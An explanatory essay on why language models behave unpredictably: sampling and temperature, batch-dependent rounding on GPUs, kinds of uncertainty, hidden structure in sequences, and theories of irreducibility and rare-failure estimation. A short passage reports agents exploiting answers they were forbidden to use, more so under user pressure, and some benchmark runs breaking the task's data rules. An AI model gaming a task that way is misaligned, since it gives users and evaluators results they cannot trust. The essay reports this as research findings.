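# Is the Unexpected Behaviour of Large AI Models Random, or Does It Have Hidden Structure?

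## What does it mean to call a model's behaviour random?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and use it in products such as chatbots and coding assistants. Even highly capable models can fail in ways that look arbitrary. The same request works once and fails the next time, or a model that handles hard problems makes a bizarre mistake on an easy one. Engineers often call such failures random, but the word covers several different things, and the sensible response to a failure depends on which of them applies.

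In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks from open-source projects. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act in steps, running commands and reading the results. One task was a small addition to Django, a framework for building websites in Python. In two runs of the same agent, with the same model, prompt and settings, the output matched exactly for 93 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

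### From probabilities to text

A trained model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training leaves behind, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. To produce one token, the program turns the text so far into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results are the model's activations. At the end comes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

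p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which sets how spread out the probabilities are. If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top token's probability rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and drops to 51% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program takes the most likely token.

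Havlík (2025) notes in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, so the same input gives the same output. Deliberate randomness enters only after the network has computed a probability for each possible next token, when the program draws one token according to those probabilities.

Even the draw is not strictly random, because almost all computers are deterministic. They use a pseudorandom generator, a formula that starts from a number called the seed and produces further numbers with no visible pattern. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes how such a number picks a token. The program puts the tokens in a fixed order, adds up their probabilities one by one, and stops at the first token where the running total exceeds the number. In the three-token example at temperature 1, the totals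 are 0.67, 0.91 and 1, so a draw of 0.30 gives the first token and a draw of 0.70 gives the second. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure, so a draw that picks a different token changes the input to every later step. A run is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or action.

The seed might come from the time of day, the processor's clock or somebody's arbitrary choice. *Heads or Tails* (2025) notes that if the random number counts as an input alongside the prompt, the model and its sampler together form an ordinary deterministic function. But only someone who has the number can use that function to predict the output. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal analysis of generative AI, describes the process as deterministic underneath but "stochastic for all practical purposes".

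Behaviour still varies at temperature 0, as it did in the two Django runs, so the draw is not the only source of variation. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two configurations used the same model at temperature 0 on web-development tasks and differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt. Their first attempts should have matched, but on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) the first-attempt result flipped between pass and fail. With a second model, 104 of 820 flipped. Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature 0 never reduced the run-to-run spread of an agent's benchmark scores and sometimes increased it.

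### Four senses of the word

In the most familiar sense, a model's behaviour is random because developers deliberately have it choose its output by a seeded random draw. A user can reduce this randomness.

A result can also depend on conditions that the user cannot see. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the variation at temperature 0 to changes in batch size. The server processes many people's requests together, and the number in each batch slightly alters the arithmetic. The system is deterministic to an operator who sees all the requests, but its output varies without explanation for a customer who sees only their own. Both descriptions are correct, because whether the behaviour counts as random here depends on what the observer can see.

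Sensitivity to small differences is a separate issue, because it concerns what happens to a disturbance after it arrives. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed the numerical inputs of two open-weight models by minute amounts. The smallest changes vanished, and large ones had orderly effects. In between, rounding errors dominated, and a disturbance near the size of a rounding error either died out in the early layers or grew enormously. This matters most when the top two tokens are almost tied. Around a tie that the researchers constructed, about 16% of neighbouring test points had different top tokens. Because the tie was artificial, this figure does not show how often ordinary text comes that close to one. But an agent's run contains many tokens, and one near-tie is enough to change what the agent does next. Sensitivity alone cannot create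 variation, since even a very sensitive program repeats itself when all its numerical inputs are identical.

In the last sense, people call a model's behaviour random because nobody could have predicted it, even if it never varies. A model may, for example, give the same bizarre wrong answer to an input every time. Havlík uses the example of a network that recognises cats. It treats a given picture the same way each time, yet no set of rules exists that would let anyone work out in advance whether it will label the next picture "cat". Havlík compares this with weather and other complex systems, whose large-scale behaviour nobody can simply deduce from their parts. The comparison is suggestive, but Havlík grants that nobody has yet worked it out in detail. Whether a better theory could ever make such behaviour predictable is partly a mathematical question about what can be predicted without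 running the computation.

A single failure can involve several of these. The Django case involved no seeded draw. It is plausible that an unseen difference in the arithmetic decided a near-tie at token 94, and that nobody could have predicted which of two harmless phrasings would lead to the broken patch. Bjarnason and colleagues blame inference software and the agents' environments in general, but did not trace this split to its physical cause.

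### Chance and missing knowledge

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, is what an observer attributes to chance. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, is what an observer attributes to not knowing something. *Position* (2025) describes, and then criticises, the usual view that more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

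The same event can count as a matter of chance or of missing knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that a coin toss is usually treated as chance, yet someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, writing about engineering risk in *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), accept this and call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it. By that test, a sampled token is a matter of chance to a customer but of missing knowledge to an engineer who can look up the seed.

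A small construction by Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that "more data" is also too vague. Let J be a hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance. Every example in the training data comes from a situation where the label is a coin flip unrelated to J. The question concerns a different situation, where the label Y simply equals J. The standard decomposition, averaged over possible datasets D, is

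H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

The left side is the total uncertainty about Y. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which would remain even for somebody who knew J. The last term is the epistemic part, which is how much knowing J would reduce the uncertainty. In the example, the total is one bit and all of it is epistemic, however large the dataset grows. One observation from the other situation brings it to zero. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only a different kind of observation would remove.

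The example is simplified, but people who test language models are often in the same position. Sending the same request a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how often it fails, but may reveal nothing about which unseen condition causes the failures. A few requests sent under a controlled server load might reveal it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes dropping the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and starting from a concrete decision and the consequences of getting it wrong. That seems unnecessary as long as anyone who uses the terms also specifies what the observer can see and do.

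A hidden cause is something that affects the outcome but that the observer does not record or control. Hidden structure means patterns in apparently random behaviour that would help someone who knew them predict it better. A random seed is a hidden cause of every sampled token, but a good random number generator produces no pattern that someone without the seed could use to predict its output. Proving that a model is deterministic therefore does not prove that its behaviour has hidden structure.

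It is also easy to see structure where the evidence is thin. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on 32 test points: 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 had mixed results. *AgentLens* takes this to mean that the variation comes from a small set of unstable points. But if all 32 points had the same 86% chance of passing each run, about 15 would pass all five by luck, and nearly all the others would have mixed results. Only the point that failed every time doesn't fit this explanation.

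### Why the answer matters

When failures come from chance at a steady rate, the remedy is to measure the rate and plan around it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) gives an example in which agents improved a program that predicts late flights. Each program's score was the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The researchers ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. For the typical pairing, scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 spread between the six averages, and a comparison based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Rejecting runs that broke the rules and keeping the best of three attempts still gave a reliably better program than one attempt, and this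 did not require knowing why any run went well or badly.

Planning by rates can go wrong because missing knowledge can make events that look independent depend on one another, a problem Kiureghian and Ditlevsen identified in engineering. In the repair-task experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If every attempt were an independent draw at that rate, the agent would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts, and fewer than 1% all five times. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, so retries help far less than the average suggests. Much of the gap arises because some tasks are easy for the agent and others are out of its reach, but that doesn't explain why the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails a single task, like the Django one.

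When engineers know the cause of a failure, they can predict it, provoke it or remove the cause. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a change to SGLang, a program for running models, that stops batch size from affecting the arithmetic. In one test, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs before the change and one after it. The change caused an average slowdown of about 34%. Prompts can also cause failures. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which agents had access to answers that they were not supposed to exploit. The agents exploited them earlier when the user applied more pressure, and an explicit instruction mostly eliminated the behaviour. The set-ups differ, so this does not explain the ten rule-breaking flight runs, but it shows that the prompt can affect similar rule-breaking.

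Failure rates alone cannot show whether a particular change would have prevented a given failure. Suppose, in an example from Beckers with numbers added, that an agent fails in 20% of runs when its prompt contains a certain line and in 30% when it does not. At least two mechanisms could produce exactly these rates. Under mechanism A, 20% of runs have a hidden condition that causes failure only if the line is present, and another 30% have one that causes failure only if it is absent. Under mechanism B, 20% of runs fail with or without the line, and another 10% fail only without it. Under A, deleting the line would have prevented every failure in runs that contained it, but under B it would have prevented none. To tell the mechanisms apart, an investigator has to replay a run with the hidden condition held fixed and only the line changed.

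Beckers does not recommend thinking of models this way in general. If the seed comes from the clock, the answer to "what would the model have written?" depends on the time of the run, which hardly anyone cares about. Beckers prefers to treat the draw as true chance and the model as the set of probabilities. That is reasonable for describing what a model tends to do, but it discards the details an investigator would need to find out why one run went wrong.

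Two claims about the scatter can be tested. The first is that some of it is irreducible. A replay with every condition fixed gives the same result, so "irreducible" has to mean that no practical observer could have predicted the outcome without running the model itself under those exact conditions. This claim gains support if predictions stop improving even as investigators record more. The second claim is that most of the scatter comes from many interacting causes that no adequate theory yet explains. It gains support each time an experimenter changes one thing and the failure rate moves, or finds an early sign of how a run will end. Both claims could be true, either of different failures or of different parts of the same failure.

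## Can a fully determined system be unpredictable in principle?

Everyone who tries to predict the output of a deterministic program can still fail. Sometimes they are looking for the wrong pattern, and sometimes they lack a single number needed for the prediction. There may also be programs whose results nobody can get faster than by running them. Researchers understand the first two cases well, but they disagree about how far the third applies to neural networks.

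### A pattern that passes for coin flips

Two fair coin tosses, recorded as 0s and 1s, give the first two symbols of a sequence. The third symbol is 0 if the tosses agree and 1 if they differ, an operation called exclusive or (XOR). The process then repeats with two new tosses. For example, the groups 011, 110 and 101 produce the stream 011110101. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, use this process, among others, to show how a regularity that an observer misses appears as randomness.

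Suppose somebody sees the stream but doesn't know where each group of three begins. Half the symbols are 0s and half are 1s, so counting them reveals nothing. Counting pairs doesn't help either, because any two neighbours are independent wherever they fall in the cycle, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 each make up a quarter of the pairs. No test that uses only one or two symbols at a time can distinguish the stream from fair coin flips.

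The structure shows up in runs of three neighbouring bits. A third of these runs are complete groups, which always contain an even number of 1s. The rest straddle a boundary between groups, and half of those have an even number of 1s by chance. The share of runs with an even number of 1s is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, compared with 1/2 for real coin flips.

Entropy measures an observer's uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has zero. The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains after the observer has studied an unlimited stretch of the past. Here, two of every three symbols are fresh tosses worth one bit each, and those two determine the third, so the entropy rate is 2/3 bit per symbol. An observer who knows the position in the cycle reaches this rate at once. For an observer who sees only the stream, the remaining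 2/3 bit is real chance, because no amount of past data predicts a fresh toss.

Without knowing the position in the cycle, an observer's predictions improve slowly. Knowing the previous symbol leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the next one, and knowing the previous two leaves 0.92 bits. By Crutchfield and Feldman's fit, the excess over 2/3 of a bit then halves with about every three further symbols. The excess never quite reaches zero, because some stretches, such as a long run of 0s, fit every position in the cycle.

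Similarly, an agent might fail whenever exactly one of two unrecorded conditions holds, such as a busy server or an unusual order of search results. Suppose each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. The agent would then fail 50% of the time on busy servers and 50% of the time on quiet ones, and its failure rate would also be 50% for either search order. Even if both conditions were logged, someone checking them one at a time would rule out both, although together they determine every outcome. Replaying a failed run with only one condition changed would immediately reveal the dependence.

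Conversely, Crutchfield and Feldman show that an observer who assumes a process has more memory than it has revealed so far will underestimate its entropy rate, making the process look more predictable than it is. They compare this to overfitting, where a model fits accidents in its data as if they were rules. The entropy rate alone also does not identify the pattern. A stream of otherwise fair flips in which every 0 is followed by a 1 has the same entropy rate of 2/3 bit, but its rule can be found by looking at pairs, since 00 never occurs.

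A sequence can look random without involving any chance. The Thue-Morse sequence, for example, starts with 1 and grows by repeatedly replacing every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10, which gives 10, then 1001, then 10010110. Its entropy rate is zero, yet an observer who predicts each symbol from the previous nine still faces 0.17 bit of uncertainty on average, and even 99 previous symbols leave about 0.01. No machine with a finite number of internal states can generate the sequence, but anyone who knows the replacement rule can compute the symbol at any position exactly.

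### Networks that keep track of the hidden position

An ideal observer of the XOR stream would hold a set of probabilities over the possible positions and revise them with each symbol. At the start, each of the three positions has probability 1/3. If the first three symbols contain an odd number of 1s, they cannot be a complete group, and the other two alignments rise to 1/2 each. An even number raises the complete-group alignment to 1/2 and lowers the others to 1/4. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and T(x) is a table of the chances of producing symbol x while moving from each hidden state to each other one, the new belief state is

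η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether neural networks learn to do this. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, only to predict the next symbol in streams from processes with known hidden states. For one process with three hidden states, the ideal belief states form a fractal, a shape that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. Using linear regression, the researchers found this shape in a flat two-dimensional slice of the last layer's 64 activations. The fit held on the 80% of inputs they had kept out of the regression, and it collapsed when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input.

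They also ran a harder test with the XOR stream. An ideal observer of this stream moves among 36 distinct belief states, many of which imply the same odds for the next symbol, so a network that tracked only those odds could merge those states. The trained network represented them separately. Distances between its internal states matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The researchers found this pattern only when they combined the activations of all the layers.

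*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later traced how successive parts of a small transformer build up the geometry. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary open language models that had not been trained on such streams. They gave the models prompts of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden processes, 30 of which they had designed for the purpose. Linear formulas recovered the belief states from the activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the internal belief at the last ten positions, the model's predictions shifted towards what the new belief implied. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on readable text steered by a hidden variable, although the model's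 belief states were noisier than an ideal observer's.

The evidence is limited because Balcells and colleagues chose processes with low entropy and distinctive geometry, and the smallest model often predicted no better than a formula that uses only the previous symbol. They also acknowledge that their interventions may work through the part of the belief that determines the next symbol. More importantly, in all these experiments researchers looked for patterns they had put into the data, not for patterns in a model's own mistakes.

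One of their findings does bear on mistakes. The main model's outputs were typically about as good as those of a formula that looks back only three to five symbols, even though its activations usually contained enough information to do better. Someone who studies only a model's outputs can therefore underestimate how much order there is inside it.

### Chaos and pseudorandom numbers

In some systems, an observer who knows the rule still cannot predict the behaviour for long. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Any error in the starting value doubles at every step, so if the observer knows that value to within a millionth, the forecast is worthless after about twenty steps. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps. This sensitivity to the starting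 point is characteristic of deterministic chaos. Crutchfield and Feldman quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who described it over a century ago and concluded that "prediction becomes impossible."

An engineer can copy a network's weights and inputs exactly, whereas a weather forecaster can never measure the air exactly. Rounding differences that grow over a run therefore prevent only people without that copy from predicting the network's behaviour.

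Pseudorandom generators are unpredictable by design. The generator's code and a seed of, for example, 256 bits fully determine billions of digits. Someone who has the digits but not the seed could in principle find it by trying all 2^256 possibilities, but no computer could finish the search. The security of the strongest generators rests on mathematical conjectures, and nobody has proved that any generator withstands every efficient attack.

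Probability still makes sense for a fully determined system, because it can describe what an observer with limited computing power should expect. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of a smart gambler who assigns a 50% probability to the trillionth digit of π being even. The digit is fixed and anyone with enough computing time could find it, but 50% is still the right probability for someone who hasn't computed it.

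The XOR stream supports Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view that the line between chance and ignorance depends on the model one uses. Someone who models the stream as coin flips attributes one bit per symbol to chance. Someone whose model includes the cycle attributes 2/3 bit to chance and the rest to not yet knowing the position. Both calculations are correct, but the model with the cycle predicts every third symbol, while the coin-flip model predicts none. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a better model exists, and whether the observer has the resources to use it, than whether the stream is "really" random.

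### Wolfram's case for irreducibility

A chaotic system can be predicted further ahead from a more exact starting value, and a pseudorandom generator can be predicted from its seed. More information may not help with a computationally irreducible process, which is one where no method of finding the outcome is much shorter than running the process. A person could know the rule and the starting point exactly and still have to work through every step.

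Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), argues that trained networks typically work through processes of this kind. His evidence comes from models simple enough to draw, such as a grid of black and white cells in which each row follows from the one above, with one of two fixed rules applied at each position. The choice of rules corresponds to a network's weights. To train the grid, Wolfram switched the rule at one random position at a time and kept each switch unless it made the result worse. This method found grids whose pattern died out after exactly 50 steps. In another experiment, 50,000 such changes produced a grid that came close to computing a simple function with jumps in it.

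Different sequences of random changes led to different grids, most of which had no recognisable mechanism. In the 50-step task, a person can design a simple solution by placing a single instance of one rule in the right spot, but the search usually found a more complicated solution.

Wolfram concludes that training selects useful pieces from an enormous stock of complicated behaviour rather than building mechanisms, much as someone might build a wall from whatever stones were lying about. The wall's particular pattern has no explanation beyond which stones were there. On this view, we should not expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does, and requiring a system's behaviour to be predictable in advance limits what it can compute.

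The experiments show that a simple search can find solutions that work and look patternless, but not that any of these solutions is irreducible. Wolfram infers that from how they look and from experience with similar systems, and the XOR stream shows that appearance can mislead. There is also at least one good counterexample. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, recalls a small network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, and then took apart. The network had learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle. Nobody had programmed this, and the researchers could recognise it only because they already knew the mathematics.

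One toy network doesn't refute Wolfram, who expects every irreducible system to contain "pockets of computational reducibility", meaning regularities that let an observer skip steps. The gas laws, which ignore individual molecules, are the standard example. Large neural networks also have some, such as the smooth curves that training produces. Wolfram is unsure whether the pockets will be in places that people care about.

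Having to run a model to learn its answer to a single request is no great obstacle, because that takes seconds. But developers want to know how often the model will fail across millions of requests that nobody has sent yet. A process can be regular on average even when there is no shortcut to each individual result. Finding a particular digit of π takes computation, for example, yet in the digits computed so far, each numeral from 0 to 9 appears about a tenth of the time.

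### The no-coincidence principle

If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would look for a reason and expect to find one. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has generalised this into the principle that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns this into a precise conjecture about computation. ARC is a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety.

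Take a circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits reversibly, so that no two inputs share an output. Consider only the inputs that end in n zeros. Does any of them produce an output that also ends in n zeros? There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and if the circuit scrambles bits as if at random, each has a chance of 1 in 2^n. The chance that not one of them does it is about

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

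With n = 10, there are about a million inputs and about a thousand expected hits. The chance of no hits is roughly e^(−1024), which is effectively zero. If a circuit has no hits, its structure ought to explain why. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has no hits because it always turns final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that a single efficient checking procedure exists for all such reasons. For every circuit with no hits, the procedure accepts some reasonably short string, a kind of certificate. For 99% of random circuits, it accepts no string. If the figure were 100%, the claim would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a famous and widely doubted statement in complexity theory, which implies that there is always a short proof when a puzzle has no solution. ARC's certificate is weaker than a proof because it gives good reason to believe that there are no hits but may, on rare occasions,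 be wrong.

Nobody has proved the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* derives a much stronger version of it, but only with an extra assumption. According to the copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle* posted for public discussion, ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and had not worked on it directly for a while, although its research plans partly rest on it.

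A trained neural network makes far better predictions than one with random weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) regards this as an outrageous coincidence that something in the network's structure must explain. The explanation imagined in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) would be a formal description for an algorithm to use, and it might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. Wolfram denies that there will be a story people can follow, and ARC doesn't promise one. They disagree about whether a network's success has any structural reason beyond the fact that training happened to select it.

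An explanation of this kind would help in estimating the chance of rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe needs three independent things to go wrong, each with a chance of one in a million. The combined chance is 10^(−18), so an evaluator would need to run the model around 10^18 times to see it happen. An evaluator who knew this structure could estimate each chance separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. ARC therefore wants estimators that work from a network's weights and do at least as well as random testing for the same computing time.

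Even a full explanation of a system's structure can leave some of its behaviour unexplained. ARC describes a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten affect the output. A quick analysis suggests that it should output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. The structural explanation, that the other 90 bits don't matter, reduces the problem to 1,024 cases, and the circuit happens to output 1 in 49% of them. Nothing explains that number further, so the only way to find it is to go through the cases. ARC calls this part "unexplainable randomness", although the circuit is completely deterministic.

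So far ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers wide networks of a simple type and lists very deep, narrow and trained networks as open problems. Trained networks are the ones that matter for real failures. The *Mike's-Eye View* describes ARC's ideas for finding their structure as "half-baked" and says the group has not yet fully understood any non-trivial example.

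Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody with feasible computing power could learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights ended up scrambled this way, they would have structure that nobody could find. To avoid this, ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording structure as it forms. Results on Wolfram's grids and ARC's random networks do not settle what happens inside a trained language model.

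### What an adequate theory would have to predict

Even a perfect theory of the XOR stream leaves 2/3 bit of uncertainty per symbol, so an adequate theory of model failures need not predict every run. It should give the probability that a particular request will fail under stated conditions, before anyone runs it, and it should predict failures better than the overall failure rate does. It should also predict the effect of changing one of the conditions, and it should hold for tasks and models it was not fitted to. If an agent fails in 20% of runs, knowing only that rate leaves 0.72 bit of uncertainty about whether each run will fail, and a theory's improvement can be measured by how much of that uncertainty it removes.

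The best predictive results in the field concern averages. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) highlights two. Mathematical studies of infinitely wide networks predict how to adjust training settings, such as the learning rate, as a model grows. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, its average prediction error, from the model's size and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. These laws have held over many orders of magnitude, and developers can use them to forecast a training run's final loss before paying for it.

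However, an average loss can hide large errors on individual tokens. The loss on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose model A has a loss of 1.0 on each of 1,000 tokens, so it gives each correct token a probability of about 37%. Model B has a loss of 0.9 on 990 of the tokens and 10.9 on the other ten. Both average exactly 1.0, but on those ten tokens model B gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 54,000, which is a confident and bizarre mistake. A scaling law that predicted the average loss perfectly would not distinguish the two models, let alone predict which ten tokens model B would get wrong.

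Nguyen finds theory weakest at prediction. Researchers often cannot use it to tell in advance when a network will remain reliable, and they have no dependable general test for whether an input is too unlike the training data. Explanations devised after a failure don't solve this problem, since several may fit the same behaviour equally well. Park adds that no systematic theory predicts which forms of reasoning will emerge at a given scale.

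Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, goes further and argues that a tractable theory of a large network is impossible, even for a future superintelligence. Such a theory would have to list billions of weights, and the only way to use the list would be to run the network. Worden compares the network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, we know only that it works in those 120 cases.

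This argument is too quick, because a list of every part is only one possible theory of a system and rarely the shortest. Physicists can describe a gas without listing its molecules, and researchers found a short theory of the network that learned clock arithmetic. The point about testing is also too strong. If the 120 tests are a random sample of the multiplications that people will ask for, passing them all gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 2.5%. Worden's point holds when later requests differ from the tests, as they often do with language models.

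Nguyen leaves the question open and accepts that these networks may have no short or humanly comprehensible description. That seems the fairer position on the evidence. But a theory can be useful without covering the whole network. The work on belief states is a small example, because the mathematics predicted the shape in the activations before anyone looked for it. If a similar theory could predict which activations precede a wrong answer, that would be progress even if the rest of the network remained poorly understood.

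Worden's own example of the steam locomotive suggests another modest target, which is to guarantee a single property. A locomotive is complicated, but it almost never leaves its rails, so its engineers don't need to study how it would behave on streets and beaches. A guarantee like this can rule out whole classes of failure without a theory of everything else. For example, engineers changed the SGLang software so that batch size no longer affects a model's arithmetic, and they did it without a theory of what the weights mean.

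## Why do identical requests get different answers?

The SGLang engineers knew which influence to remove because Horace He had already traced it. Writing for Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, he described sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. The answers should all have been the same, but he got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

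All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, which ended partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, but something caused eight runs to diverge.

### From the order of addition to the load on the server

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Standard double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits. Storing the exact sum of 0.1 and 10^20 would take more, so the 0.1 is lost and (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0. Doing the subtraction first, as in 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20), gives 0.1. Horace He took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals.

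A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer. This work usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU), where small programs called kernels divide it among many processing units in whatever way is fastest. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives a minimal example with two processing units and a request that needs the sum a + b + c + d. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum to keep both units busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests are in the same batch, both units have enough work without splitting the sum, so one unit adds all four numbers from left to right. The two results are mathematically equal, but rounding can make their last digits differ.

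Other customers' requests change only how the kernel groups the additions; their data never enters the sum. He demonstrated the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differed by as much as 1,669, although this was a harsh test because large positive and negative terms nearly cancelled.

Batch size depends on the load on the server, so the rounding does too. Horace He replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers to the same request were identical. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on an ordinary SGLang server, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

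### Why thread timing was the wrong suspect

The order in which GPU threads finish does not normally explain why identical requests get different answers, although it had been the usual explanation. A GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel, and they finish in an unpredictable order. Some kernels let each thread add its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready, so the total depends on which thread finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, attributes the order of the additions to thread scheduling. But the calculation that a trained language model performs to produce a token normally includes no such step.

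If thread timing caused the differences, repeating exactly the same calculation would sometimes give a different result. Horace He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a similar check on whole models in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, processing each text alone twice and then in a batch. The two solo passes chose the same tokens in every valid run, while a batch of 32 changed 62 of 32,640 token choices in one small model.

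Their measurements also look like the work of a few fixed calculation paths rather than noise. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced exactly the same statistics, presumably because the kernels added numbers in the same order for all three. The disturbance was 8 times larger in BF16, a 16-bit format that many servers use, than in FP16, another 16-bit format. This matches the difference in precision, since BF16 stores three fewer binary digits than FP16 and 2^3 is 8.

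The batch explanation has at least one exception. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran a single request alone on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and still got different texts. The variation stopped when they switched off the cuDNN library's code for attention (the step in which a model combines information from different positions in the text). They did not establish what varies inside that code, so thread timing remains a possible cause.

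### How one changed token becomes a different answer

Rounding usually changes the choice of token only when two are almost tied. In the H100 runs, the leading token's score dropped from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, and a competing token took the lead. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only numbers that are 0.125 apart, so this was the smallest change possible. A lead of 0.125 makes a token about 13% more likely than its rival. Yuan and colleagues show a pair of runs that differ in this way. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, both had about 46.65%, and the model chose "have".

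*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often changing the batch changes the next token in five open models. Given identical preceding text, this happened at only 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. In four of the models, the replacement was always among the three highest-scoring tokens. In the fifth, a small reasoning model, about 10% of the replacements ranked below the top 50, which near-ties in score don't explain.

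Even a low rate of token changes makes a long answer likely to diverge. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, changed tokens at 0.48% of steps on one set of mathematics problems. If that rate applied evenly to every step, about 62% of 200-token answers would diverge somewhere, and 99% of 1,000-token answers would.

Yuan and colleagues describe small numerical errors that accumulate as the text gets longer, but Chu and colleagues found no such build-up. Inside the network, the difference between the batched run and a reference run stayed flat until the first changed token. It then jumped, by a factor of 41 in one measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, because from that point the model was continuing a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the output text by comparing answers generated one at a time with answers to the same requests on a busy server.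 The first few hundred tokens typically agreed, but after the first difference the two texts almost never had the same token in the same position.

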